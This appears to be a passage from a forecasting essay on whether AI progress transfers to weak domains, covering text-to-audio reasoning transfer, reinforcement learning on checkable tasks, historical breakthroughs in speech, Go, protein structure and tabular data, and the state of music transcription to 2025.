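Transfer from text to sound has to overcome a further difference, because reasoning about a sound requires hearing it correctly first. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, measured the two abilities separately in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts text, images, video and sound. They trained it on text alone, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and compared it with a copy trained on video and sound:

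| Version of the model | Reasoning about video and sound | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 | 77.4 |
| After training on text | 49.4 | 76.4 |
| After training on video and sound | 47.4 | 79.1 |

Text training improved all nine reasoning scores and lowered all seven perception scores. The perception tests included two sets of questions about musical performances, on which the model's scores fell by 1.6 and 0.1 points. A short final stage of training on video and sound raised the average perception score to 78.5 and kept most of the reasoning gain.

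The kind of text mattered too. Models improved most when they trained on questions about written scripts that described scenes, speech and sounds, which closely resembled the test. General and mathematical problems produced only about half the gain. *TRON* (2026) reports something similar for images. Training on spatial puzzles raised scores on geometry questions about angles and lengths by 12.6 points, although the pictures looked different. *TRON* also compared models that had each trained on one kind of visual task. The model whose training images looked most like a benchmark's images scored highest on only one of ten benchmarks. Whether the training task uses the same skill as the test seems to matter more than whether it looks similar.

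A model can score higher on audio questions without getting better at interpreting sound. According to *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026), models can answer many questions in MMAU, a widely used audio test, from the words alone, and reinforcement learning on text can raise audio scores. In *SeePhys Pro* (2026), models improved at illustrated physics problems even when researchers hid the images during training. That gain nearly disappeared when the researchers also deleted the text of the training problems. *Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025) reports that training a model on visual problems raised its score on MMAU's music questions by 3.0 points, but this gain may not reflect better interpretation of sound either.

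Reasoning can even make performance worse. The *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025) describes audio models that did better with little or no step-by-step reasoning, because their reasoning had become disconnected from the sound. Training a model to base its reasoning on acoustic features solved this problem. The report concludes that reasoning can transfer between text and audio, but the model still needed training with audio to use it.

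Transcribing music is mostly perception. Better reasoning might help a model choose between two plausible readings of an unclear chord, but Cheng, Wang and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that training on text would help it hear the chord.

### Tasks that no program can check

Some people expect gains on checkable tasks from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to spread to work that has no automatic check, such as giving good advice. Others expect each domain to improve only with training of its own.

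Yin and colleagues tested both expectations with 5,000 prompts per training run. Training on mathematics with automatically checked answers raised their model's score on AlpacaEval, a conversation benchmark, from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training instead on conversations with a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score whole answers, raised it to 61.2%. Mathematics training therefore produced a little under half the gain from conversation training. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts scored only 30.3%, so more checkable data did not close the gap.

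Some of the early gain may have been easy because the base model had not yet been trained as an assistant. The later difference does not seem to come from longer or better formatted answers. On a second conversation benchmark, which corrects for length and formatting, the mathematics-trained model scored 62.8% and the conversation-trained model scored 77.0%.

The experiment supports the view that domains need their own training, but it also shows that the training signal doesn't have to come from a program. If people collect enough judgements to train a reliable reward model, a training method used in other domains can also work in one that lacks automatic checks.

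*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how uneven progress has become within software engineering (SWE). Redwood estimated that by March 2026 public models had a 50% chance of completing some software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. The estimate covers only tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. These time horizons were about 20 times as long as those on METR's tasks, whereas the post's author had expected a factor of four. The evidence comes largely from demonstrations and the author's own trials. AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work in two very large software projects, but made roughly a week's progress at most on a research task that required better ideas.

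Redwood Research attributes the gap to two benefits of being able to check the work. Developers can use the checks to train the model, and the model can use them while working, by writing tests and correcting its mistakes until they pass. The author thinks models do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks only developers can check. Performance seems to drop much less from tasks only developers can check to tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

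If so, software's lead comes partly from the chance to keep trying, and better training in mathematics cannot give another domain that chance. For example, a music transcription system working on a new recording lacks the list of correct notes it would have in training, so it cannot easily locate its mistakes.

A Redwood Research post is also pessimistic about whether judgement, meaning the ability to make sensible choices when the right one isn't obvious, transfers between domains. The author's impression is that judgement improves more slowly than other abilities, and that it comes mainly from pre-training or from reinforcement learning in the same domain. The author estimates that pre-training progresses at perhaps a half to a third of the speed of AI overall. At that rate, a domain that depended on pre-training alone would take two to three years to improve as much as AI overall does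 in one. That is slow compared with software, but may still be much faster than the domain's past progress.

Both sides can accept Yin and colleagues' numbers and still disagree about judgement. A useful test would train a model on many kinds of checkable work, then have experts grade its work in a field left out of the training. Conversation is a weak substitute for such a field because nearly all of a language model's training text is relevant to conversation.

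### What small models can show about frontier models

Experiments on small models can show that a kind of transfer is possible and reveal side effects such as the damage from imitation. They are less informative about how much transfer to expect in the most capable models. The experiments described here used models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and most of the controlled training runs used only a few thousand to 47,000 problems.

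Most of these experiments also started from Qwen models, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of experiments on varied models would. Cheng, Wang and colleagues repeated their text training on other models and got average reasoning gains of 5.1 and 3.2 points for two of Google's Gemma 4 models, compared with 9.6 for the larger Qwen model they trained in the same way. If Qwen's pre-training was unusually rich in mathematics and reasoning, experiments on it will overstate the transfer in other models.

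Evidence on how model size affects transfer is mixed. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found nearly the same pattern of transfer in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that gains grew more with model size in the training domain than outside it.

Experiments on these small models could overstate or understate how broadly training helps frontier models. Frontier models have already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so their scores already include any gain from initial training in reasoning, and further training on mathematics may have narrower effects. But they have also learned from more pre-training data, so fewer domains will be scarce in it, and there should be more skills for reinforcement learning to draw out.

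A frontier developer could measure the transfer directly by keeping one domain out of its reinforcement learning and testing the model on that domain before and after the training. Outsiders cannot do this, because companies rarely disclose which domains they train on.

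## What happened when new techniques reached other slow fields

Most of the training experiments test model transfer. Evidence about method transfer comes from the history of fields that adopted a technique from elsewhere. In the four cases here, that technique was deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. AI improved greatly at speech recognition, the board game Go and protein structure prediction after researchers applied deep learning to them. It improved later and much less at prediction from tables of mixed data.

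### Speech recognition

Since the 1990s, researchers have tested speech recognition on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between pairs of strangers on a set topic. They measure the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, omits or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that a Cambridge University system reached 19.3% in an official evaluation in 2000, a result its developers credited to "careful engineering". The estimated rate for people was about 4%.

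Deep neural networks modelled the sounds of speech much better than the Gaussian mixtures (combinations of bell-shaped curves) used in older systems. By 2015, several groups easily reached error rates of 12–14% with much simpler systems, and a more elaborate IBM system reached 8.0%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, then reported 5.8% for Microsoft's system and 5.9% for professional transcribers. On calls between friends and relatives, the system's rate was 11.0% and the transcribers' was 11.3%.

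The best error rate therefore fell by 59% in the 15 years to 2015, and then by another 28% in less than two years. At the average pace of the earlier period, it would have fallen by about 11% in two years. That period includes the first gains from deep learning, so progress before deep learning was probably even slower.

IBM's researchers disputed the claim that Microsoft's system had matched people. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they reported that expert transcribers asked to do a high-quality job made fewer errors than Microsoft had measured. The machines had improved either way, but whether they matched people depended on how carefully the transcribers worked.

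The outcome suggests that a lack of better methods had held the field back. Researchers already had a large public collection of recordings and an automatic way to score results, and the new method did better with less engineering. Some later gains came from methods that had succeeded in other fields. IBM, for example, attributed part of its 2017 improvement to residual networks, which had already improved image recognition.

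A forecaster in the early 2000s could have seen that neither data nor scoring was an obvious obstacle. That would have been a reason to suspect that the method was holding back progress, but not to expect a better one soon.

### Go

*Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, July 2014) reported that the best Go programs played only like strong amateurs on the full 19-by-19 board, although a computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. One of these programs, Crazy Stone, had beaten a top professional after starting with four free moves, known as a four-stone handicap. Go programs had improved rapidly from about 2005, then more slowly.

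A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and estimates who is winning in the resulting positions, largely by adding up the value of the pieces. This works badly in Go, where a player may have more than 250 possible moves and a single stone has little value of its own. Schaeffer and colleagues thought it best to skip the estimate and used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many random games from a position and counts how often each side wins. They believed that this search, with a little added knowledge of Go, would eventually match the best human players.

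Five months later, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported a different approach. A convolutional network detects the same small patterns anywhere in a grid, such as the pixels of an image. Large convolutional networks had transformed image recognition since 2012, and Maddison and colleagues thought they might also do well on a Go board. They trained a 12-layer network on 160,000 games from an online server to predict each player's next move.

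The network predicted the move correctly in 55% of positions, compared with 35% and 39% for some of the strongest earlier programs. It won 97% of its games against GnuGo, a traditional program, without looking ahead. Against Pachi, a program that used Monte Carlo tree search, it won 47% of games when Pachi simulated 10,000 games per move and 11% when Pachi simulated 100,000. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, independently reached 44% accuracy with a smaller network in the same month.

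*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) presented AlphaGo, which combined a network of this kind with tree search and a second network that estimated who would win. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and 77% of its games against the program Crazy Stone when it gave Crazy Stone a four-stone head start. It also beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. No program had beaten a professional at the full-sized game before, and people had thought this was at least a decade away.

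Go had an unusual advantage, because a program could generate its own data. AlphaGo's second network first learned from games between people, but it memorised their outcomes. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The developers then had one of their networks play against itself and took 30 million positions, each from a separate game. After the second network was trained on these positions, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. The approach works in Go because a computer can apply the rules and determine the winner without human help.

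Experts had been right that programs lacked a good way to judge positions. Many of them had also concluded that no program could learn one, and this was wrong. The bottleneck was probably a combination of method and computing power. Researchers had tried convolutional networks on Go since 1994, and some had even trained them through self-play, but the networks were small. Maddison and colleagues' own tests show how much size mattered:

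| Network | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |

(A filter is one of the patterns that a layer looks for.)

By mid-2014, a forecaster could have known that large networks worked on images, that a Go board resembles an image, and that the published attempts at Go had used much smaller networks. Those facts justified expecting an improvement, but they didn't show that a program would beat a professional within two years.

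### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take years, so biologists have tried for half a century to predict it from the amino acid sequence. Since 1994, they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. Organisers provide the sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, and assessors score the predictions without knowing who made them.

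*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains the contest's main score. The score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. If these are 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the score is 60. A prediction that scores about 20 is largely random, one that scores 50 has the right overall shape, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too.

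Overall progress largely stopped after the 2002 contest and did not resume until 2016, and some researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem. Smaller advances continued. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, reported improvements over copying the best single known structure. But some gains came from having more known structures to copy. *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker* notes that results had largely levelled off by 2014 once researchers corrected for the larger database.

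Researchers had long suspected that they could predict protein structures better by first predicting which amino acids touch each other. When two amino acids touch, mutations in one tend to accompany mutations in the other, and biologists can see these paired changes by comparing related proteins. Early methods examined one pair at a time and could not distinguish direct contacts from indirect relationships. From about 2010, new statistical methods considered all pairs together and did much better. In 2017, researchers showed that deep learning could predict contacts well even when few related proteins were known, and could also estimate distances between amino acids.

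In the 2018 contest, several leading groups used deep learning to predict distances, and the best scores on the hardest proteins rose from about 40 to over 60. AlphaFold, DeepMind's first entry, ranked first overall but produced the best model for only about a third of the proteins. Lupas and colleagues describe its performance that year as more incremental than transformational.

The change in 2020 was far larger. AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4, similar to the scores of structures determined by experiment. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next-best models scored below 60. One assessor remarked that the anonymous group was either close to solving the problem or cheating. Lupas and colleagues proposed a check that would be hard to cheat on, using a protein whose structure they had failed to work out for almost a decade despite having experimental data. With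 AlphaFold2's models, they could solve it readily.

AlphaFold2 borrowed an important component, attention, from language processing. Attention lets a network give more weight to the parts of its input that matter most for a given calculation. DeepMind also trained the whole system to improve the final structure, instead of training one part to predict distances and using a separate procedure to build the structure from them.

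This case also suggests that methods were the bottleneck, but only because researchers had already solved the shortage of data. Decades of publicly funded experiments had produced a large archive of solved structures. The CASP contest gave developers a clear target and made it hard for them to deceive themselves. The organisers made it blind because earlier researchers had sometimes "predicted" structures they already knew.

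By 2016, overall scores had improved little for more than a decade, but contact predictions, an important part of the problem, were becoming more accurate. A forecaster who followed that accuracy had good reason to expect overall scores to rise in 2018, although even the assessors did not expect the results of 2020.

### RNA as a comparison

Like proteins, RNA molecules are chains that fold into complex shapes. CASP began testing predictions of RNA structure in 2022, in the hope that deep learning could do for RNA what it had done for proteins. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that deep learning was still no better than traditional methods in the 2024 contest, which had 42 RNA targets. Almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was already known, and there was no apparent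 improvement since 2022.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the public archive contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, though they allow that RNA may be inherently harder to predict. Either way, the comparison is useful because the contest was the same and developers had the same advances in deep learning. A forecaster could also have checked the suspected bottleneck beforehand by counting the structures in the archive.

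Predictions for proteins that bind to one another also fit this explanation. They became much more accurate between the 2020 and 2022 contests, but antibodies bound to their targets remained difficult to predict. Deep learning systems rely on evolutionary traces of which parts of two molecules touch, and these traces are probably missing for antibodies.

Music transcription also had little training data, because few recordings were aligned with scores. In that respect RNA was a closer precedent for it than single proteins were, at least until someone found another source of training data.

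### Tables of mixed data

A company might want to predict which customers will cancel a subscription, using a table with one row per customer and columns for age, location and past purchases. The standard tools for this are based on decision trees, which make predictions from the answers to a series of simple questions, such as whether a customer is over 40. The strongest methods combine many trees. AI was not weak at such tasks compared with people, so this case is a narrower test than the other three. It tests whether a technique that had transformed several fields would also beat the established method here.

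For years, deep learning did not overtake tree-based methods on tabular data. *A Survey on Deep Tabular Learning* (2024) lists attempts to apply it to tables between 2016 and 2020. One of them, SuperTML, turned tables into images for a convolutional network to process. Another adapted the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) found that tree-based methods were still the best on medium-sized tables, even without counting deep learning's longer training time. It examined the methods' inductive biases, the assumptions that make some patterns easier for a method to find than others, as a possible explanation.

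Later systems narrowed the gap. TabPFN is a foundation model for tables, trained in advance so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), a report on a later version, cites the 2025 *Nature* paper on TabPFN. That paper's title refers to accurate predictions "on small data", which is only part of the field.

*TabArena* (2025) made a broader comparison, testing 16 models on 51 representative datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates, in about 25 million runs. The best deep learning models, and foundation models on small datasets, performed as well as or better than boosted trees, the strongest tree-based methods. The datasets and models differed from those in the 2022 study, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison, but it is still good evidence that the old ranking no longer held for small and medium-sized tables.

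Developers have continued to work on the approach. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists seven foundation models on TabArena, alongside seven tree-based methods and five other neural networks. In *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developers report that their own models beat all others on TabArena by a large margin for the computing time they need. The benchmark's tables have up to 100,000 rows, and the developers also describe tests on tables with up to a million.

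The slow response suggests that the available deep learning methods did not suit the data. Convolutional networks exploit the fact that nearby points on a Go board affect one another, as nearby pixels in an image do. But the columns of a customer table have no natural order. They also mean different things from one table to the next, which makes it hard to reuse what a network has learned. Foundation models address this by learning in advance how to handle many different tables. But TabArena also found good results from TabM and RealMLP, ordinary networks that train on one table at a time, so better network design must account for some of the progress.

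A forecaster could have noticed these differences in 2016 and expected deep learning to progress more slowly on tabular data than on Go. They would have found it much harder to predict whether deep learning would catch up in three years, in nine or never.

### The four histories side by side

| | Speech recognition | Go | Protein structure | Tables of mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position beforehand | 19.3% of words wrong in 2000, against about 4% for people | Strong amateur level in 2014, with progress slowing | Little overall progress from 2002 to 2016 | Trees still ahead of deep learning in 2022 |
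| What experts thought was missing | Unclear, though Cambridge credited its 2000 result to careful engineering | A way to judge positions, which many thought no program could learn | Reliable predictions of which amino acids touch | Assumptions that suit tables |
| What arrived | Deep networks in place of Gaussian mixtures | Large convolutional networks and self-play | Deep learning for distances, then training of the whole system together | Better network designs and foundation models |
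| Time from first attempts to success | Well established by 2015 | About 20 years from the first small networks, but one year from the first large ones | Six years to the gains of 2018, eight to AlphaFold2 | About nine years to match or beat trees |
| Size of the change | Errors down to 8.0% in 2015 and 5.8% in 2016 | A 5–0 win over a professional | From about 40 to over 80 on the hardest proteins | From behind to level or somewhat ahead |
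| Likely bottleneck | Method | Method and computing power | Method, once the data existed | Method suited to the data |

*Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019) dates the first use of deep learning for contact prediction in CASP to 2012. Overall scores were still flat in 2014, so a forecaster that year could reasonably have concluded that researchers had tried deep learning on proteins and that it had not helped much.

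This complicates the advice to rely on a domain's old growth rate once a capable team has tried the new technique and failed. Capable teams tried neural networks on Go, proteins and tabular data years before those networks succeeded. The advice holds only if the failed attempt used roughly the same version and scale of the technique as is available now. The small Go networks of the 1990s were a poor test of what a 12-layer network could do. The RNA results of 2022 and 2024 are a much better test, because developers could already use the methods that had succeeded with proteins.

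Supporters of a technique can explain away any failure by saying that the next version will be different. They have a stronger case if results were still improving as networks grew, as they were in Go, or if an intermediate measure was rising, as contact accuracy was for proteins. Without either sign of progress, repeated failure should count heavily against the technique.

Progress also depends on who makes the attempt. DeepMind produced both AlphaGo and AlphaFold. One version of AlphaGo ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, probably far more than most university groups could have used. But the 2018 gains in protein structure prediction came from several groups, so DeepMind's resources do not fully explain them.

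### Remembered successes

Three of these four fields changed dramatically, but this is no evidence that slow fields usually do, because people write histories mostly about breakthroughs. When a new technique makes no difference in an obscure field, the result may be one forgettable paper or none at all. Even the disappointing results on tabular data are well known partly because so many people use tree-based methods.

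This bias affects estimates of how often a technique succeeds more than it affects explanations of a particular case. We can learn about the role of data from the contrast between proteins and RNA, however we heard about it. But to estimate how often a technique succeeds, a forecaster needs a list of fields that someone compiled without knowing whether the technique had worked in them.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) partly addresses this question. It examined 38 trends in technology, such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and then gains 200 units in five years. It has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump robust if the earlier trend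 was clear enough that the new result plainly departs from it.

| Kind of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 20 | 53% |
| More than 10 years and robust | 16 | 42% |
| At least 100 years | 15 | 39% |
| At least 100 years and robust | 12 | 32% |

Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 18 had no jump equal to even ten years of progress. Ten events, including the first atomic bombs and the first transatlantic telegraph, produced all the robust jumps of a century or more. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats the shares of trends with jumps as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

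The shares also cover long periods, in some cases thousands of years, whereas a forecaster usually cares about the next decade. Robust jumps of a century or more occurred on average 0.001 times per year in each trend, which implies about a 1% chance of one in ten years. AI Impacts found that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, so a field that produces one new data point a year would have about a 13% chance of one in ten years. The second figure is probably more relevant to an active research field, because the yearly average includes long stretches of history when hardly anyone was trying.

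Neither figure is the probability that AI will improve usefully in a domain where it is weak. The slower a field was moving, the smaller the gain that counts as a century's progress. If protein scores had been rising by 0.2 points a year, the 20-point gain of 2018 would have counted as about 100 years of progress.

Famous breakthroughs often produce no large jump on this measure. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress when AlexNet, the network that began deep learning's rise in image recognition, won a major contest in 2012, although there were only two years of earlier results for comparison. It also found no such jump in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in US deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived.

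The type of measure seems to matter too. Jumps of more than ten years occurred in 13 of 16 trends in a single product feature, such as the size of ships, but in only two of six trends that came closer to measuring what people wanted from the product. The samples are small, but the difference is a reason for caution about a jump in a score that measures just one part of a task.

People could have foreseen some of the jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of intercontinental missiles, which in 1957 abruptly raised the record speed for a weapon crossing the Atlantic. Rockets had been improving faster than aircraft, but they did not affect the record until they could travel far enough. A missile has to be extremely fast to coast across an ocean, so the first one with enough range was bound to raise the record sharply. Similarly, contact prediction improved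 for years before it had much effect on the best predicted protein structures. When the overall score in a weak domain is flat, it is therefore worth checking whether some component is improving.

Other jumps contradicted what experts thought possible. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a new type that worked at around that temperature, and a year later they found one that worked above 90 kelvin. AI Impacts estimates that the record temperature then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. As in Go, a widely accepted argument that something was impossible was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

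None of the 38 trends shows what happens when people bring an AI technique into a new field, so the study is only a rough guide. CASP is a smaller but more relevant sample, because its assessors report on every category whether or not anyone has made progress. In 2024, deep learning was well ahead of older methods for single proteins, protein complexes and small molecules bound to proteins. Results were generally poor for RNA and for molecules that take several shapes, unless a similar structure was already known. Deep learning therefore succeeded in three of five categories, but most entrants used some version of AlphaFold, and all five categories are close to the problem it was built to solve. The success rate in more distant fields is probably lower.

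## Music transcription up to 2025

Deep learning's effect on music transcription was as uneven as its effect on proteins and RNA. By 2024, the best system for solo piano scored 98% on the field's most popular piano dataset. A leading system for bands, released the same year, scored 12% on commercial pop songs, or 29% on a more lenient measure. A forecaster in 2025 had to work out why the same techniques had done so much better with solo piano than with bands.

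### Why transcription is hard

A note on a piano or violin is a mixture of frequencies. The lowest, the fundamental, normally sets the pitch we hear, and the others, called harmonics, lie at or near multiples of it. When several notes sound together, many of their harmonics coincide. The fundamentals of a C major chord (C, E and G) are in the ratio 4:5:6, so every third harmonic of C falls on a harmonic of G, and every fifth falls on a harmonic of E. Benetos, Dixon and colleagues, in *Automatic Music Transcription: An Overview* (2019), calculate that 47% of C's harmonics, 33% of E's and 60% of G's coincide with harmonics of the other notes in the chord. A system can't directly determine which note produced the energy at one of these shared frequencies.

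Musicians make this harder by playing in time with one another, because a system can't use timing to separate notes that start together. Instruments with similar timbres, such as the violin and viola, are easy to confuse even when a system finds the right pitches. The same instrument also sounds different in another room or when someone else plays it, and producers add effects such as reverb, which blurs one note into the next.

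The end of a note is often ambiguous. A piano string's sound fades gradually, so an annotator could mark the end when the pianist releases the key or when the string stops sounding, which may be much later if the pedal is down. Researchers often ignore note endings for this reason.

### Lists of notes and sheet music

Most systems produce a list of notes in MIDI, a standard digital format that records each note's pitch, start, end and loudness. Sheet music also needs beats and bars, the key, the division of notes between the hands, and marks for loudness and phrasing, according to Nam's lecture slides *Automatic Music Transcription* (2026). For example, a MIDI file may show that a note lasts 0.48 seconds, but a system must work out the tempo before it can write that note as a crotchet. It also needs the key to choose between C sharp and D flat, which are the same note on a piano.

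*Automatic Music Transcription: Challenges and Future Directions* (Benetos, Dixon and colleagues, 2013) points out that conventions also differ between styles. A classical score usually contains every note, while a pop score may give only the melody, the chords and perhaps the bass line. The standard tests check the list of notes, so a system can do well on them and still produce sheet music that is hard to read.

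### How researchers score a transcription

The start of a note is its onset and the end is its offset. On the most common measure, onset F1, a predicted note is correct if it has the same pitch as a note in the reference transcription and starts within 50 milliseconds of it. Precision is the share of predicted notes that are correct, recall is the share of reference notes that the system found, and

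F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A stricter version also requires the offset to be right to within 50 milliseconds or 20% of the note's length, whichever is greater. Multi-instrument F1 ignores offsets but requires the right instrument. In their report on a 2025 contest, *Advancing Multi-Instrument Music Transcription*, Chaturvedi, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) calculate this F1 separately for each instrument in a piece and take the unweighted average.

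In this invented example, a piano plays three notes and a flute plays one (times are in seconds):

| Reference | System's output | Onset | Onset and offset | Onset and instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano C4, 0.00–1.00 | Piano C4, 0.02–0.95 | Right | Right | Right |
| Piano E4, 0.00–1.00 | Piano E4, 0.03–0.60 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Piano G4, 1.00–2.00 | Piano G4, 1.08–2.00 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
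| Flute C5, 1.00–2.00 | Piano C5, 1.01–1.98 | Right | Right | Wrong |

Three of the four notes have the right pitch and onset, so onset F1 is 0.75. It falls to 0.5 if offsets count, because the system ended E4 too early. Multi-instrument F1 averages the F1 scores for each instrument. The system labelled four notes as piano and got two right, a precision of 0.5. It found two of the three real piano notes, a recall of 0.67, so F1 for the piano is 0.57. F1 for the flute is zero, so the average is 0.29. If the system had labelled the one flute note correctly, the average would have been 0.83. Low multi-instrument scores can therefore come from wrong labels as well as wrong notes.

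### From violin duets to the plateau

*Transcribing the Jazz Ensemble* (Riley, 2025) traces attempts to follow several pitches at once back to 1977, when Moorer used rules about harmonics to transcribe violin duets. From 2003, researchers adapted a technique called non-negative matrix factorisation from image processing. It represents each note by a template of its frequencies, then finds the combination of templates that adds up to the recorded sound. MIREX, an annual contest for systems that analyse music, began in 2005 with simpler tasks such as finding beats and the starts of notes.

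In their 2013 review, Benetos and colleagues wrote that accuracy seemed "to have reached a limit" even though the field was very active. These are the best MIREX results they reported for music with several instruments:

| Measure | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the pitches in each short slice of sound | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Onset F1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
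| F1 with onset and offset | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Scores clearly plateaued for pitches in short slices of audio but not for whole notes, where the best onset F1 rose by 0.15 in three years. Much of that rise came from a single system in 2012. Benetos and colleagues treated this system as an exception that had only raised note scores to the level of the pitch scores.

The test data were too scarce to measure progress well. Researchers commonly evaluated their systems on twelve 30-second clips, and the MIREX development set lasted 54 seconds. The team with the best pitch scores from 2009 to 2011 had supplied some of the test recordings.

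In 2012, transcription was not yet more accurate for piano than for music with several instruments. The best onset F1 was 0.66 for piano and 0.65 for several instruments, although the piano recordings were real and the others were synthesised. A forecaster in 2013 would have had little reason to expect the scores to diverge.

### Solo piano after deep learning

A piano note is loudest, and easiest to identify, at its start. *Onsets and Frames* (Hawthorne, Elsen and colleagues, 2017) used this by training one network to detect onsets and another to detect which notes were sounding. The system began a note only if the onset network also detected its onset, which removed many brief false notes.

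Hawthorne and colleagues trained and tested their model mainly on MAPS, a piano dataset, using synthesised pieces for training and recordings of a real player piano for testing. Its F1 score for note onsets was 82.3%, compared with 50.9% for the best earlier research system they tested and 54.0% for Melodyne, a commercial program. When note offsets were also scored, its F1 was 50.2%, compared with 23.1% for the earlier research system. They had rebuilt that system for the comparison, so the new method, rather than better data, probably explains most of the gain.

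They then added noise, reverb and other effects to the training audio to get more out of the same data, but accuracy did not improve. They concluded that they needed many more recordings of real pianos, with notes exactly aligned to the audio. Only 60 of the 270 recordings in MAPS came from real pianos.

*Enabling Factorized Piano Music Modeling and Generation with the MAESTRO Dataset* (2018) describes a dataset of 172 hours of performances from nine years of the International Piano-e-Competition, about ten times as much as earlier datasets. The pianos recorded every key press as the contestants played, so nobody had to label the notes by hand. According to Riley's history of the results, training an existing network design on MAESTRO raised the best score on MAPS to 86.4%.

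On MAESTRO's test recordings, the best onset F1 rose from 95.3% in 2018 to 98.3% in 2024. These figures probably overstate how well the systems would do on an unfamiliar piano, because the training and test recordings may share rooms, instruments and microphones. One 2023 system scored 97.4% on MAESTRO but only 85.1% on MAPS, where the 2018 system had scored higher. By 2024 the best result on MAPS was 90.4%, or 93.0% after researchers corrected timing errors in its reference notes that had made some correct transcriptions count as mistakes.

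### Moving from piano to other instruments

Even within music transcription, systems trained on piano did not transfer well to other instruments. In their 2019 overview, Benetos and colleagues ran the piano system Onsets and Frames on an organ recording, and it added false notes, mostly in the octaves above and below the real ones. Riley shows that a later piano system made similar octave errors on solo guitar.

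Transferring methods from piano to guitar transcription worked better. Unlike competition pianos, guitars don't record their own notes, so Riley aligned existing guitar scores in time with recordings of the same pieces and used the pairs as training data. The system reached 91.2% onset F1 on GuitarSet, a set of guitar recordings. Riley used a network design from piano transcription without improving it, which is good evidence that guitar transcription had lacked training data rather than a suitable method. The 2013 review had recommended aligning scores with recordings and noted that nobody had tried it on a large scale.

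### MT3 and YourMT3+

Magenta, a Google research project on music, aimed to build a single system that could transcribe any combination of instruments. It started with piano, replacing the specialised networks with a standard transformer of the kind used for text. The transformer took in slices of sound and produced a sequence of note events. On a strict measure that included note offsets and loudness, it scored 82.2%, compared with 80.9% for the best specialised system.

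Magenta built MT3 in 2021 by adding instrument names to the events that the transformer could output and training it on nearly all the available datasets together. Pooling the datasets helped most with the smallest ones, but it also combined data with different timing errors. MT3 sometimes switched instrument labels in the middle of a phrase, for example from violin to cello. YourMT3+, which other researchers released in 2024, improved the network and added training data, including new mixtures of instruments taken from different datasets.

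By 2021, a well-equipped team had applied modern methods to multi-instrument transcription, so a forecaster could no longer attribute the low scores simply to a failure to try transformers.

### The 2025 challenge

The 2025 Automatic Music Transcription Challenge tested systems on 76 new pieces by five professional composers, each about 20 seconds long. The organisers made the task easier than transcribing ordinary music. Each piece used at most three of eight permitted instruments, including no more than one string instrument. Tempos were moderate, and the rules excluded trills, grace notes and swing rhythms. A program synthesised the audio directly from the notes, so the reference transcriptions were exact and there was no singing.

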